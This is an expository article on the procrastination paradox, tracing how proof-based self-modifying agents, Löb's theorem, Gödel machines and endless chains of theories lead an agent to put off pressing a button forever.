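# The procrastination paradox: agents that can always put off their goal

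## What lets an agent put off a goal forever

In the procrastination paradox, an agent could achieve its goal at any time but always finds what looks like a good reason to wait, so it never acts. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, whether a person, a program or a mathematical idealisation of either. The paradox is a problem in decision theory, which studies how agents with goals should choose, and in the formal study of agents that can rewrite their own programs.

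Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* describes a simple form of the paradox, in which an agent wants somebody to press a button at some time and does not care when. At each time step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces exactly the same situation one step later with exactly the same program. The agent reasons that its later self will either press the button at the next step or hold off, and that it would hold off only if it had found an argument that the button would still be pressed. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that waiting does no harm, and it waits. The same argument works at every later step because nothing in it depends on the time, so the agent keeps waiting and never presses the button.

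Waiting at any one step is harmless as long as the agent presses the button later. The harm comes from waiting forever, and the agent never faces that as a single choice it could accept or refuse.

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's short technical note *The Procrastination Paradox*. He wrote it during or just after a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI published it as one of seven brief reports on the workshop's results. The note sets out a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of mathematical theories, each of which proves the next one trustworthy. Yudkowsky named this result the Procrastination Theorem. Fallenstein and Soares compare the agent to a person who is always going to do some piece of work "later". Other writers have since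 used the name for related puzzles, including one about a button whose prize grows for as long as the agent doesn't press it.

### Policies, successors and the horizon

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation it may meet. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines it as a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns an action. An agent that counts the steps has a policy of pressing the button at step 1, another of pressing it at step 2, and so on without end. All of these fulfil the goal equally well. Its one other policy is to always wait, which fails. If the agent keeps no count, every step looks the same to it, so a fixed rule must return the same action every time. It can then only press at once or never press. It has no policy of waiting now and pressing later, although the argument for waiting depends on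 one.

The successor is the agent that decides at the next step. It may be a rewritten version of the present agent, a new agent, or the same agent a moment later. Fallenstein and Soares treat these cases alike, and count leaving one's program unchanged as one more choice of successor. The argument for waiting depends on the agent trusting its successor's reasoning, and it makes little difference how the successor came about.

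The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts outcomes, and it is infinite if there is no last step. Suppose the machine shuts down after step 100. At step 100 no successor remains to press the button, so the argument for waiting no longer holds and the agent presses it. It may have waited for 99 steps, but it reaches its goal. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) sets such a horizon by giving its agent a finite lifetime, a fixed number of steps after which the agent cares about nothing. With an infinite horizon, there is no step at which waiting clearly fails.

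### Indifference, ever-better options and shifting preferences

Endless delay has more than one source, and the differences matter because a cure for one may do nothing for another.

The button agent delays because it doesn't care when the button is pressed and believes that a successor will press it. Waiting would lose some value if an earlier press were worth a little more, and pressing now would be the only safe choice if the agent didn't believe a successor would act. The belief is false because every successor also holds it and so also delays.

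An agent can also put off its goal forever without being mistaken about anyone, if waiting always pays more. For example, a press at step 1 might pay 1/2, a press at step 2 3/4, and a press at step 3 7/8, with each further step halving the remaining gap to 1. At every step, pressing one step later would pay more. The least upper bound of these payoffs is 1, which means that none of them exceeds 1 and no smaller number caps them all. But no step pays 1, so the payoffs have no maximum and no option is best. An agent told to take the best option has nothing to take, and one that only compares pressing now with pressing one step later waits forever and collects nothing. As the chosen step moves later, the payoff approaches 1, but the policy looks more and more like never pressing, which pays 0.

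Shifting preferences can also lead an agent to keep putting off a goal. In *Rational procrastination*, the philosopher Schwarz describes a Professor Procrastinate who owes somebody an important phone call but would rather play Farmville, an online farming game. The professor values present pleasure above later pleasure. At noon, his best plan is therefore to play now and call in the afternoon, since a few hours' delay hardly matters. By the afternoon, playing then has become the present pleasure, so his best plan is to keep playing and call early the next morning. His noon plan was right by the preferences he had at the time, but those preferences have since changed.

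The three agents would respond differently if each could commit at the start to a date for acting. The button agent would accept any date. The agent with the growing prize would wish, whatever date it chose, that it had chosen the next one. The professor at noon would choose that afternoon, and he would benefit from a device that held him to it. Schwarz suggests that the professor bet a colleague that he will have made the call by four o'clock. Unlike the other two, the professor can procrastinate even over a finite period, such as a year.

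In real cases these causes combine. Late in his wasted year, Schwarz's professor stops making plans and asks what his later self will actually do. If his later self will call anyway, he may as well play now. If it will never call, he should call now, because a few unpleasant minutes today are better than months of guilt. He picks up the phone. But then he reasons that if he is about to call now, he would presumably call in the afternoon too, so he puts it down. Once he has put it down, he no longer has a reason to expect the afternoon call. Schwarz describes this as an unstable decision problem, in which leaning towards either option makes the other look better. He thinks it is a problem only for causal decision theory, in which an agent weighs what its act would cause. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for, so the professor would in effect compare always calling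 with never calling, and would presumably call.

The button agent's belief has the same weakness, since every decision to wait is evidence against the trust that justified it. Unlike the professor, the agent doesn't notice this.

### How weights on the future reverse a choice

The professor's trouble comes from how he weighs the future. The standard way to write down such weights is discounting, which gives outcomes less weight the later they come. Discounting keeps the total reward finite when rewards go on forever, and it also expresses a preference for getting things sooner.

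Exponential discounting, which computer scientists usually call geometric, multiplies by the same factor γ, below 1, at each step. With γ = 0.9 the weights on today, tomorrow and the days after run

1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656, ...

Hyperbolic discounting gives an outcome k steps away the weight 1/(1 + κk), where the number κ sets how steeply the weights fall. With κ = 1 they run

1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25, 0.2, ...

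In the exponential line, each weight is nine-tenths of the one before. In the hyperbolic line, each further day of delay removes a smaller fraction of the remaining weight. The first day removes half, the second a third and the third a quarter. A one-day delay that starts a month from now removes about 3 per cent.

Lattimore and Hutter give the example that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, they prefer $100 on the spot to $110 the next day. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 reproduce this. Seen from today, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so the larger sum wins. Thirty days later the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so the choice flips even though no new information has arrived. An exponential discounter's choice cannot flip in this way, because the comparison always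 comes down to 100 against 110γ, whatever the date. With γ = 0.9, 110γ is 99, so the person takes the $100 both times. With γ = 0.95, it is 104.5, so the person chooses to wait for the $110 both times.

A way of discounting is time-consistent if an agent that makes a plan under it still prefers that plan when the time comes to carry it out. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023), the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among weights that depend only on how far off an outcome is, only discounting at a constant rate has this property. Lattimore and Hutter allow the weights to change with the agent's age as well, and they prove an exact condition for time-consistency. The weights that the agent uses at any later time must equal its original weights on the remaining steps, all multiplied by one common factor. This is sufficient because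 a common factor doesn't change how the agent ranks plans. Strotz's result follows because, when weights depend only on distance, the condition requires a constant ratio between the weights of consecutive steps, which is exponential discounting. Other rules also meet the condition, including a fixed lifetime, which puts full weight on every step up to a set date and none afterwards.

An agent can put off its goal forever if its horizon moves along with it, as an example from Lattimore and Hutter shows. Their agent counts only the present step and the next one. It can collect a prize once, and the prize rises the longer it waits, from 2/3 at the second step to 3/4 at the third and on towards 1. At the first step, its best plan is to wait and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it also counts the third, so it now plans to wait and collect 3/4 there. It keeps waiting in this way and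 receives zero. The rising prize contributes to the failure, but the agent always has a best plan because it counts only two steps. If its horizon had stayed fixed at the second step, it would have collected 2/3 there.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, produced a similar delay in a simulation where the prize does not grow. Their agent, which knew the rules completely, could take a reward of 4 at any step, or forgo it for six steps running and earn 1,000. Under exponential discounting, it never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier. Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1.8, it planned at every one of 200 steps to take the 4 now and start on the 1,000 at the next step. It never started, and ended with 792 points when steady effort would have earned 33,000. The run illustrates the pattern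 well but is a poor guide to the exact settings that produce it. The agent planned by an approximate search, and the paper's formula, worked out by hand, gives starting at once a value of roughly 100 and the recorded plan roughly 89.

Economists model human delay using preferences that shift like this. For example, *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) studies a person who is only partly aware of her own lack of self-control.

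### How a consistent theory can prove a falsehood

The original button agent does not discount, since it does not care when the button is pressed, and its preferences never change. It keeps putting off the press because of a false belief, which it reaches by proof in the versions that Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares studied.

A formal theory consists of axioms, which are starting statements in a precisely defined language, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a rule, so a program can check it line by line. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if it proves only true statements about the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every sound theory is consistent, because contradictions are false. But some consistent theories are not sound,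 and the button agent goes wrong by reasoning in such a theory.

A theory can prove something false without ever contradicting itself. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, the axiom "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic." If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as practically all mathematicians believe, this axiom is false. Yet adding it produces no contradiction. If it did, Peano arithmetic could refute the axiom and thereby prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this kind can do that. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent but unsound. It proves that some number encodes such a proof, but also proves that 0 doesn't, that 1 doesn't, and so on for each particular number. These statements cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers, but deriving a contradiction from them would require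 checking every number, which no finite proof can do.

The agent's problem has this same form, with steps in place of numbers. A consistent theory can prove that the agent will press the button at some step and also prove, for each particular step, that the agent does not press it then. A designer who checked only whether the theory was consistent would miss this problem.

Consistent but unsound theories turn up in work on self-modifying agents. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving its own soundness, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the soundness of the next. Fallenstein reports in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that every theory in that sequence is consistent but unsound.

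## The button and the agent that acts on proofs

An informal argument can contain an unnoticed mistake, but Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that a precisely defined agent can follow the button argument too. Their mathematical model describes an agent that departs from its default behaviour only if it has a proof that it loses nothing by doing so.

The agent has a fallback action, which it takes by default, and a suggester, which is a program that searches for a better action. The suggester receives the agent's observation and returns either an error or an action with a proof. A verifier then checks the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the fallback.

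Write EU(o, a) for the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. This is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write f(o) for the fallback. The suggester must prove, in some fixed theory T, that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

Fallenstein and Soares call this statement the target theorem. T could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for practically all ordinary mathematical proofs. The agent needs only the definition of EU and never has to calculate it, just as one can prove that one sum is larger than another without working out either.

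This design allows for a clever but untrustworthy suggester, because the agent rejects any suggestion that lacks a valid proof. The fallback can be something simple like doing nothing, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If all of T's theorems are true, the agent never does worse than its fallback, because it takes either the fallback or an action that T has proved to be at least as good. The designers make this argument from outside the agent, and they rely on T being sound. A problem arises when the agent has to make the same argument about a successor.

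According to the announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), the paper that started this line of work, one reason to require proofs is that small risks accumulate when a program rewrites itself repeatedly. If a program rewrites itself a thousand times, with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each time, its chance of getting through all the rewrites is only about 37 per cent. Statistical testing leaves some such risk at every rewrite, whereas proofs from true axioms add none. The announcement includes the caveat that the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

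### Judging a successor without predicting it

An action in this model includes the internal state in which the agent leaves itself, so a rewrite is an action like any other, and the suggester needs a target theorem for it. The value of a rewrite depends on what the successor will do. Write o′ for the successor's observation, s(o′) for its act and f′(o′) for its own fallback. The rewrite is then worth the average of EU′(o′, s(o′)) over the possible observations, where EU′ is expected utility as of the next step. (The full equation has a further term for the chance that something breaks the boundary between agent and world, so that the next step no longer consists of an observation and an act.)

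Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove this equation. They also assume that T can prove that the agent would lose nothing, compared with its present fallback, if the successor only ever took its own fallback. It remains to prove that the successor never does worse than that:

EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)) for every o′.

The model has only finitely many observations, so the agent could in principle run its successor's program on each one and check the results. But it would then have to do all of its successor's thinking in advance. Fallenstein and Soares make this point in *Vingean Reflection* about backward induction, the standard method of planning from the last step back to the first. An agent that could work out at the start what it would do in every future situation could hardly be less intelligent than its later versions, so it would have little reason to improve itself.

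Their example of the alternative is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves in every position, or they would have been world-class players themselves, but they knew from its code that it was trying to win. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the demand for this abstract reasoning the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than oneself.

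Reasoning abstractly, the agent can tell from its successor's program that, whatever the successor observes, it will either take its fallback or take an action for which its verifier has accepted a proof. If the successor takes the fallback, the inequality holds trivially. If it acts on a proof, the agent knows that the proof exists but hasn't seen it. The agent therefore needs a principle for inferring "this is true" from "the successor's theory proves this". If the successor uses the same theory T, that principle is self-trust. With self-trust, the agent can carry out in T the designers' own argument for the design, and so approve its successor.

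### The button argument line by line

Now give this agent the button. Its reasoning runs:

1. Suppose the agent does not press the button now.
2. At the next step the same program faces the same situation, and it either presses or waits.
3. If it presses, the agent reaches its goal.
4. If it waits, it has found a proof that a press will still come.
5. Whatever it proves is true, so in this case too the agent reaches its goal.
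6. Both cases end in a press, so waiting now is as good as pressing now.

The first four lines follow from how the agent works. Line 5 is self-trust, and the argument depends on it more than it seems to. Since every self waits, the case in line 3 never comes up, and each self has a proof that a later self will press the button.

The formal version needs a single observation, which we can leave out of the notation, and two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting. Pressing has value 1. Waiting leads to the same situation with the same program, so its value is the value of whatever that program does. If s is the action that the agent's program returns, then

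EU(1) = 1 and EU(0) = EU(s).

The fallback is to press. To make the agent wait, the suggester must therefore prove EU(0) ≥ EU(1), and it can do so in four steps:

- (a) Either s = 1, or T proves EU(0) ≥ EU(1). This follows from the program, because the agent gives up its fallback only for a valid proof.
- (b) If s = 1, then EU(0) = EU(1), by the definition of EU(0).
- (c) If T proves EU(0) ≥ EU(1), then EU(0) ≥ EU(1).
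- (d) So EU(0) ≥ EU(1) in either case.

Lines (a) and (b) use ordinary mathematics, and (d) just combines the cases. Only (c) uses self-trust. If T contains (c) as an axiom, a competent suggester can find this proof, the verifier will accept it, and the agent will wait.

If the agent waits, then s = 0, and the definition of EU(0) reduces to EU(0) = EU(0), which any number satisfies. The value at each step depends on the value at the next, and no step fixes a value independently. In the situation the equations are meant to describe, nobody presses the button, so waiting is worth 0, but the proof gives it a value of 1.

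### Löb's theorem

Self-trust looks like a modest thing to ask of a theory. Anyone who uses T presumably believes what it proves, so adding that belief to T as an axiom should change little. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it changes everything. Let T be a theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let P be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem says:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

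In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of P only if it already proves P.

The derivation uses some basic facts about proofs. If T proves a statement, then T also proves that it proves the statement, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that T can reproduce. If T proves A and proves "if A, then B", it also proves B. T can prove both of these facts about itself. For any statement P, there is also a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Logicians construct such self-referential sentences with the technique Gödel used for his incompleteness theorems.

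Suppose now that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Reason inside T:

1. Assume that T proves L.
2. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because L is equivalent to that.
3. T also proves that T proves L.
4. Putting these together, T proves P.
5. By the supposition about P, it follows that P.

Lines 1 to 5 give a proof in T of "if T proves L, then P". That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T therefore also proves "T proves L", which together with "if T proves L, then P" gives a proof of P in T.

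If T has full self-trust, it proves "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P, including 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1, and every statement follows from that contradiction. Gödel's result about consistency proofs already covers this case, since "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent. A designer can write down an extension of ZFC that has full self-trust, but the extension is inconsistent. An agent that uses it can prove that every action is at least as good as its fallback, so its verifier will pass any suggestion that comes with the right proof, however harmful.

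Trusting T about fewer statements doesn't avoid this if they include the one on which the delay depends. The button agent needs only one instance of self-trust, line (c), and Löb's theorem applies to each statement separately. If T contains line (c), it proves EU(0) ≥ EU(1) from that line alone, without using any facts about the agent's program.

### The same agent with ordinary set theory

Suppose instead that the agent and its successors all use plain ZFC, which mathematicians generally take to be consistent. Line (c) is no longer available, so the four-step proof fails. The agent then takes its fallback, which is to press the button.

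A cleverer suggester would not change this. Suppose it found a valid ZFC proof that someone will press the button later if the agent waits now. The verifier would accept the proof and the agent would wait. Because every later step is the same, the agent would wait at all of them. ZFC can reproduce the agent's calculation, so it could also prove that nobody ever presses the button, which would make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, no suggester can get this agent to wait.

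ZFC can sometimes prove that waiting is harmless, but only when the proof doesn't affect what the agent does. For example, if the suggester always returns an error, ZFC can prove that the agent's next self will press the button by default. But the suggester never returns that proof, so the agent presses the button now.

This protection can also keep the agent from accepting a useful rewrite. Suppose the suggester proposes a copy of the agent with a faster suggester and the same verifier, still using ZFC. The designers would approve the copy by the argument they used for the original agent. The agent can't use that argument, because it would have to prove in ZFC that whatever the copy proves in ZFC is true, and this can't be proved in ZFC. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It doesn't depend on the new program being strange or powerful, since the agent can't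 even justify keeping its old program by general reasoning, unless that program is the fallback.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The agent refuses both the endless wait and the harmless rewrite because each would require it to trust proofs it hasn't seen. Anyone who removes the obstacle by letting the agent trust such proofs therefore has to check that the button problem doesn't come back. One approach is to give each successive agent a different theory.

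### Does the argument depend on proofs?

Fallenstein and Soares claim that the informal button argument doesn't depend on how the agent works inside and "merely requires a sufficient amount of trust" in the successor's reasoning. Much of the paradox's interest depends on this claim. In the discussion under the 2013 announcement, one commenter objected that the proof-using agent was only one of a vast number of possible models of AI, so work on it was very unlikely to matter for the AI people eventually build. That objection would be hard to answer if the button argument could mislead only proof-using agents.

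There is good evidence that the paradox doesn't depend on formal proof. If we replace "found a proof" in line 4 with "concluded", the informal argument reads just as well. Formal versions of the argument also defeat two other attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, neither of which relies on a single theory that fully trusts itself. One uses an endless series of different theories, and the other uses probabilities in place of proofs.

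But trust alone isn't enough to produce the paradox. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the argument as an induction with no base case. The argument shows that the goal is safe at one step if it is safe at the next, but never that it is safe at any particular step. According to the comment, this can only happen if the line of successors is endless, so a guaranteed last step is enough to get the button pressed.

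That is right about the informal argument, but a guaranteed last step would not fix an agent with full self-trust. The agent would have no later step to defer to, but its theory would still be inconsistent and so would prove everything, including that waiting at the last step is as good as pressing.

The example also assumes that the agent is indifferent to delay and accepts any action "at least as good" as the fallback. If the target theorem required an action to be strictly better, a suggester with a sound theory could never justify waiting, because pressing already has the highest possible value.

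In this example, "a sufficient amount of trust" means complete certainty. Pressing now is worth exactly 1, so waiting is acceptable only if it is also worth exactly 1. If the agent allows a one-in-a-million chance that no successor will ever press, waiting is worth 0.999999 and the agent presses. This kind of doubt would keep most agents that people could actually build from procrastinating, provided they still have it after reasoning about themselves.

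### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The idea of a machine that rewrites itself based on proofs predates the button example. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the environment and the machine's own initial code. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program has higher utility than keeping the current one. The machine switches as soon as the searcher finds such a proof, provided there is still time to act on it. The new program may overwrite almost anything, including the searcher.

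Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is optimal in the sense that making it is better than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This is because "carrying on" already includes every switch the machine might make later, so a proof that switching now is better covers them all.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. This is enough if the machine runs for a finite time and everything that happens in that time can be computed. The theory can then refute any false comparison by calculation, and if it is consistent, it cannot also prove that comparison. A machine that runs forever needs sound axioms, because a consistent but unsound theory can still prove that the button will be pressed when it never is.

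Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a version of their own agent whose fallback is to keep running as a Gödel machine. They find that it faces the usual Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it can't justify rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares consider that undesirable.

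Their other objection is that the machine can't prove its own axioms consistent. Before it switches, it must prove that switching is better than carrying on with those axioms. If the axioms were inconsistent, the machine could later prove anything, and its searcher might happen to produce a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any switch is strictly better than carrying on. They conclude that their argument for approving rewrites doesn't work for Gödel machines.

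Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, but he is not worried, since humans can't do much either if no proof of an improvement exists. That is a weak reply to the Löbian obstacle, because humans readily approve the faster copy that the agent has to refuse.

One of his examples suggests a better reply. He thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of some subroutine in the searcher is worthwhile. Such a proof can compare the old and new programs action by action. Both programs rely on the same axioms, so the proof need not show that the axioms are trustworthy. This helps only if the new program does much the same things as the old one, but sooner. Because of the lucky inconsistent machine, it may also require the machine to accept switches that are no worse than carrying on.

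Schmidhuber offers that relaxed rule as an alternative to the strict one. The choice affects the button problem because the four-step argument can only show that waiting is no worse than pressing. If the axioms are sound, the strict rule would never let the machine switch from a program that presses the button to one that waits.

The strict rule has the opposite problem if the machine starts out waiting. To press now, it must prove that pressing now is better than waiting. But if it can prove this today, it can presumably prove it tomorrow with the dates shifted. Waiting today would then lead to a press tomorrow, and pressing today would be no better. A machine with sound axioms therefore never finds the proof and never presses the button, even though it has proved nothing false.

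Schmidhuber's own example of an easy proof avoids this problem because the reward is repeated. His machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever again and again, so it loses a reward with each step it spends on something else, and a short proof can show that it should start now.

### Checked self-modification in 2026

Programs that modify themselves under the control of a proof checker have since become practical. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a general pattern for them. A proposer, which may be a person, a search program or a language model, suggests a change to a system and supplies evidence for it. A gate, ideally small and mechanical, admits or rejects the change. This resembles the suggester and verifier, but Amin has working examples.

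The main one is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level can inspect and change the rules for running the level below it. Every change must come with a proof that the system remains a conservative extension of the original, which roughly means that old programs still give the same results. Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies the proof. Amin's gate accepts a change that makes (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4, since this gives a meaning to a new kind of expression and leaves (+ 1 2) equal to 3. It rejects a change that doubles every numerical result. The gate's rules can also change, but only through the gate one level up.

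None of this removes the Löbian obstacle. Amin's system doesn't have to prove that Lean's proofs are true, because its users trust Lean's small core, which stays the same while everything around it changes. The obstacle arises when an agent has to justify that trust for itself. The system's guarantee that changes won't break what already worked also differs from the one the button agent needs, because a system could satisfy it forever without getting anything done.

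A fixed checker may be enough for many purposes. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about research on self-approving agents, thinks the Löbian obstacle matters for AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter would be more excited about research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets the AI built on top of it become very powerful. Amin leaves the harder case open. Her list of unsolved problems includes the proof theory of systems that reason repeatedly about their own soundness, and a theory of which combinations of system and gate can never work.

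## An endless line of successors, each trusting the next

An agent can't approve a successor that uses the same theory, but it can approve one that uses a weaker theory. These theories can form a hierarchy. Level 0 is Peano arithmetic, and level 1 adds, for every statement φ, the axiom "if level 0 proves φ, then φ". Level 2 adds the same kind of axioms about level 1, and so on. If Peano arithmetic is sound, so is every level, because each one adds only true axioms. No level has such axioms about itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't make any level inconsistent.

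An agent at level 7 can approve a successor at level 6, which can approve one at level 5. After seven rewrites the agent is at level 0 and has no weaker theory to give a successor. The levels run out even if the agent never improves itself, because keeping the same program also counts as choosing a successor. An agent that starts at level 1,000,000 and makes one decision a second reaches level 0 in less than twelve days.

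Here the agents delay pressing the button only briefly. The agent at level 7 trusts level 6, so it waits, following the button argument. The agents at levels 6 to 1 wait for the same reason. The agent at level 0 can't use that argument, so it takes its fallback and presses the button at the eighth step.

Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the line of successors. *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021) describes how Alan Turing and later Solomon Feferman continued hierarchies of this kind past all the finite levels. A level above the finite ones contains all of their axioms, so an agent there can approve a successor at any finite level, say a trillion. After that, each successor must be at a lower level than the one before, as in the finite case. Logicians number the further levels with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers, and every descending sequence of ordinals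 ends.

Theories can't prove each other consistent in a circle either. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) note in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* that if theory A proved B consistent and B proved A consistent, A could combine the two proofs to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. The same is true of a circle of any length. The remaining option is a line of theories that never ends and never repeats.

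### A chain with no lowest level

Number the theories in the order in which the agents use them. The first agent uses T₀, its successor uses T₁, and so on without end. The obvious definition is

Tₙ = Peano arithmetic + "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ", for every statement φ.

This defines T₀ in terms of T₁, T₁ in terms of T₂, and so on, with no starting point. The mathematician Will Sawin, with some help from Fallenstein, showed that the definition is still meaningful. According to Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, equations like this have exactly one solution, if theories with the same theorems count as the same theory.

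Unfortunately, only a chain of inconsistent theories satisfies the equation. Such a chain works because if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, Peano arithmetic can verify this by checking the proof, and the trust axiom then lets Tₙ conclude that 0 = 1. Although no theory in this chain refers to itself, the chain is as useless as a theory that fully trusts itself.

The logician Albert Visser found a way to avoid the contradiction, and Łełyk and Walsh give a slightly different version of his method. Each theory has its trust axioms only if a condition holds, which we can call the guard. The guard for Tₙ is that no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If such a number existed, every theory from that point on would be a base theory with no trust axioms. As far as anyone knows, there is no such number, so every theory has its trust axioms and proves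 the next one sound.

The guard blocks the argument that made the unguarded chain contradictory. Each theory in the chain can prove that the guard holds for any particular n, but none can prove that it holds for every n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent.

The proof that the guarded chain is consistent begins by supposing the opposite of what everyone believes about ZF:

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent. Then some first number k encodes a contradiction, so T_k is the plain base theory.
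2. T₀ is then only k levels above the base theory, in an ordinary finite hierarchy, and ZF can prove that every such hierarchy is consistent.
3. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Turned round, this is "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
4. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZF could verify this by checking the contradiction line by line. ZF would then prove its own consistency, and only an inconsistent theory can do that.

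So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. If T₁ contained a contradiction, T₀ would prove that as well, and so would be inconsistent. T₁ is therefore consistent, and the same reasoning applies to every later theory in the chain.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain is of the same kind and is consistent if ZFC is. MIRI researchers nicknamed it Marcello's waterfall, after Herreshoff's first name. An agent that uses T₀ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and the line of successors never has to end.

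### Every theory in the chain is wrong

According to the theorem in Yudkowsky's note, if every theory in an endless series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the soundness of the next, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which all the theory's axioms hold. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. A theory with only nonstandard models is unsound, because its axioms cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers.

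A short proof uses the button. Line up agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, where agent n uses Tₙ. Write Bₙ for the statement "some agent after agent n presses the button", and give every agent this rule: agent n presses exactly if Tₙ does not prove Bₙ. The rule mentions Bₙ, which in turn depends on the rule, but the technique behind Gödel's self-referential sentences makes this legitimate. Now reason inside Tₙ about the next agent:

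1. Agent n+1 either presses or doesn't.
2. If it presses, then some agent after agent n presses, so Bₙ is true.
3. If it doesn't press, then by its rule Tₙ₊₁ proves Bₙ₊₁.
4. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so some agent after agent n+1 presses.
5. That agent also comes after agent n, so Bₙ is true in this case too.

So Tₙ proves Bₙ for every n. By the rule, no agent then presses, so every Bₙ is false and each theory in the chain has proved a false statement.

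The endless chain avoids the Löbian obstacle but brings back the procrastination paradox. The proof doesn't use Löb's theorem, and no theory in it trusts itself. Tₙ proves that some later agent presses the button, but for any particular agent, it can check that agent's proof and conclude that the agent waits. In a nonstandard model, the press happens at one of the extra "numbers", after every step an agent could actually reach.

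A reader of the note pointed out that the theorem requires a single formula of arithmetic that defines the whole chain of theories, a condition the note doesn't state. The rule for agent n refers to Tₙ for an unspecified n, so without such a formula we couldn't write down the statement Bₙ. An AI that builds its own successor meets this condition automatically, because its program must have some method of working out the next theory, and arithmetic can define any method that a program can follow.

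### A chain of true theories

Each theory in an endless chain must therefore trust the next one less than completely. In work with Paul Christiano at the December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein replaced trust in the next theory's soundness with trust in its consistency. In the repaired chain, which MIRI researchers called the consistency waterfall, Tₙ is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

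For any particular n, Tₙ can check the "if" part by computation, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The argument from Visser's chain shows that all the theories are consistent if ZFC is. Here, though, consistency is enough to make them sound, because the only axiom Tₙ adds to Peano arithmetic is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if the condition holds. Since Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, that axiom is true.

Logicians already knew that chains like this exist. Łełyk and Walsh credit the result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, who answered a question from Haim Gaifman. They also state that if a program can list a chain of consistent theories, Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent. So although the theories in Fallenstein's chain can verify each link separately, Peano arithmetic can't verify all the links at once.

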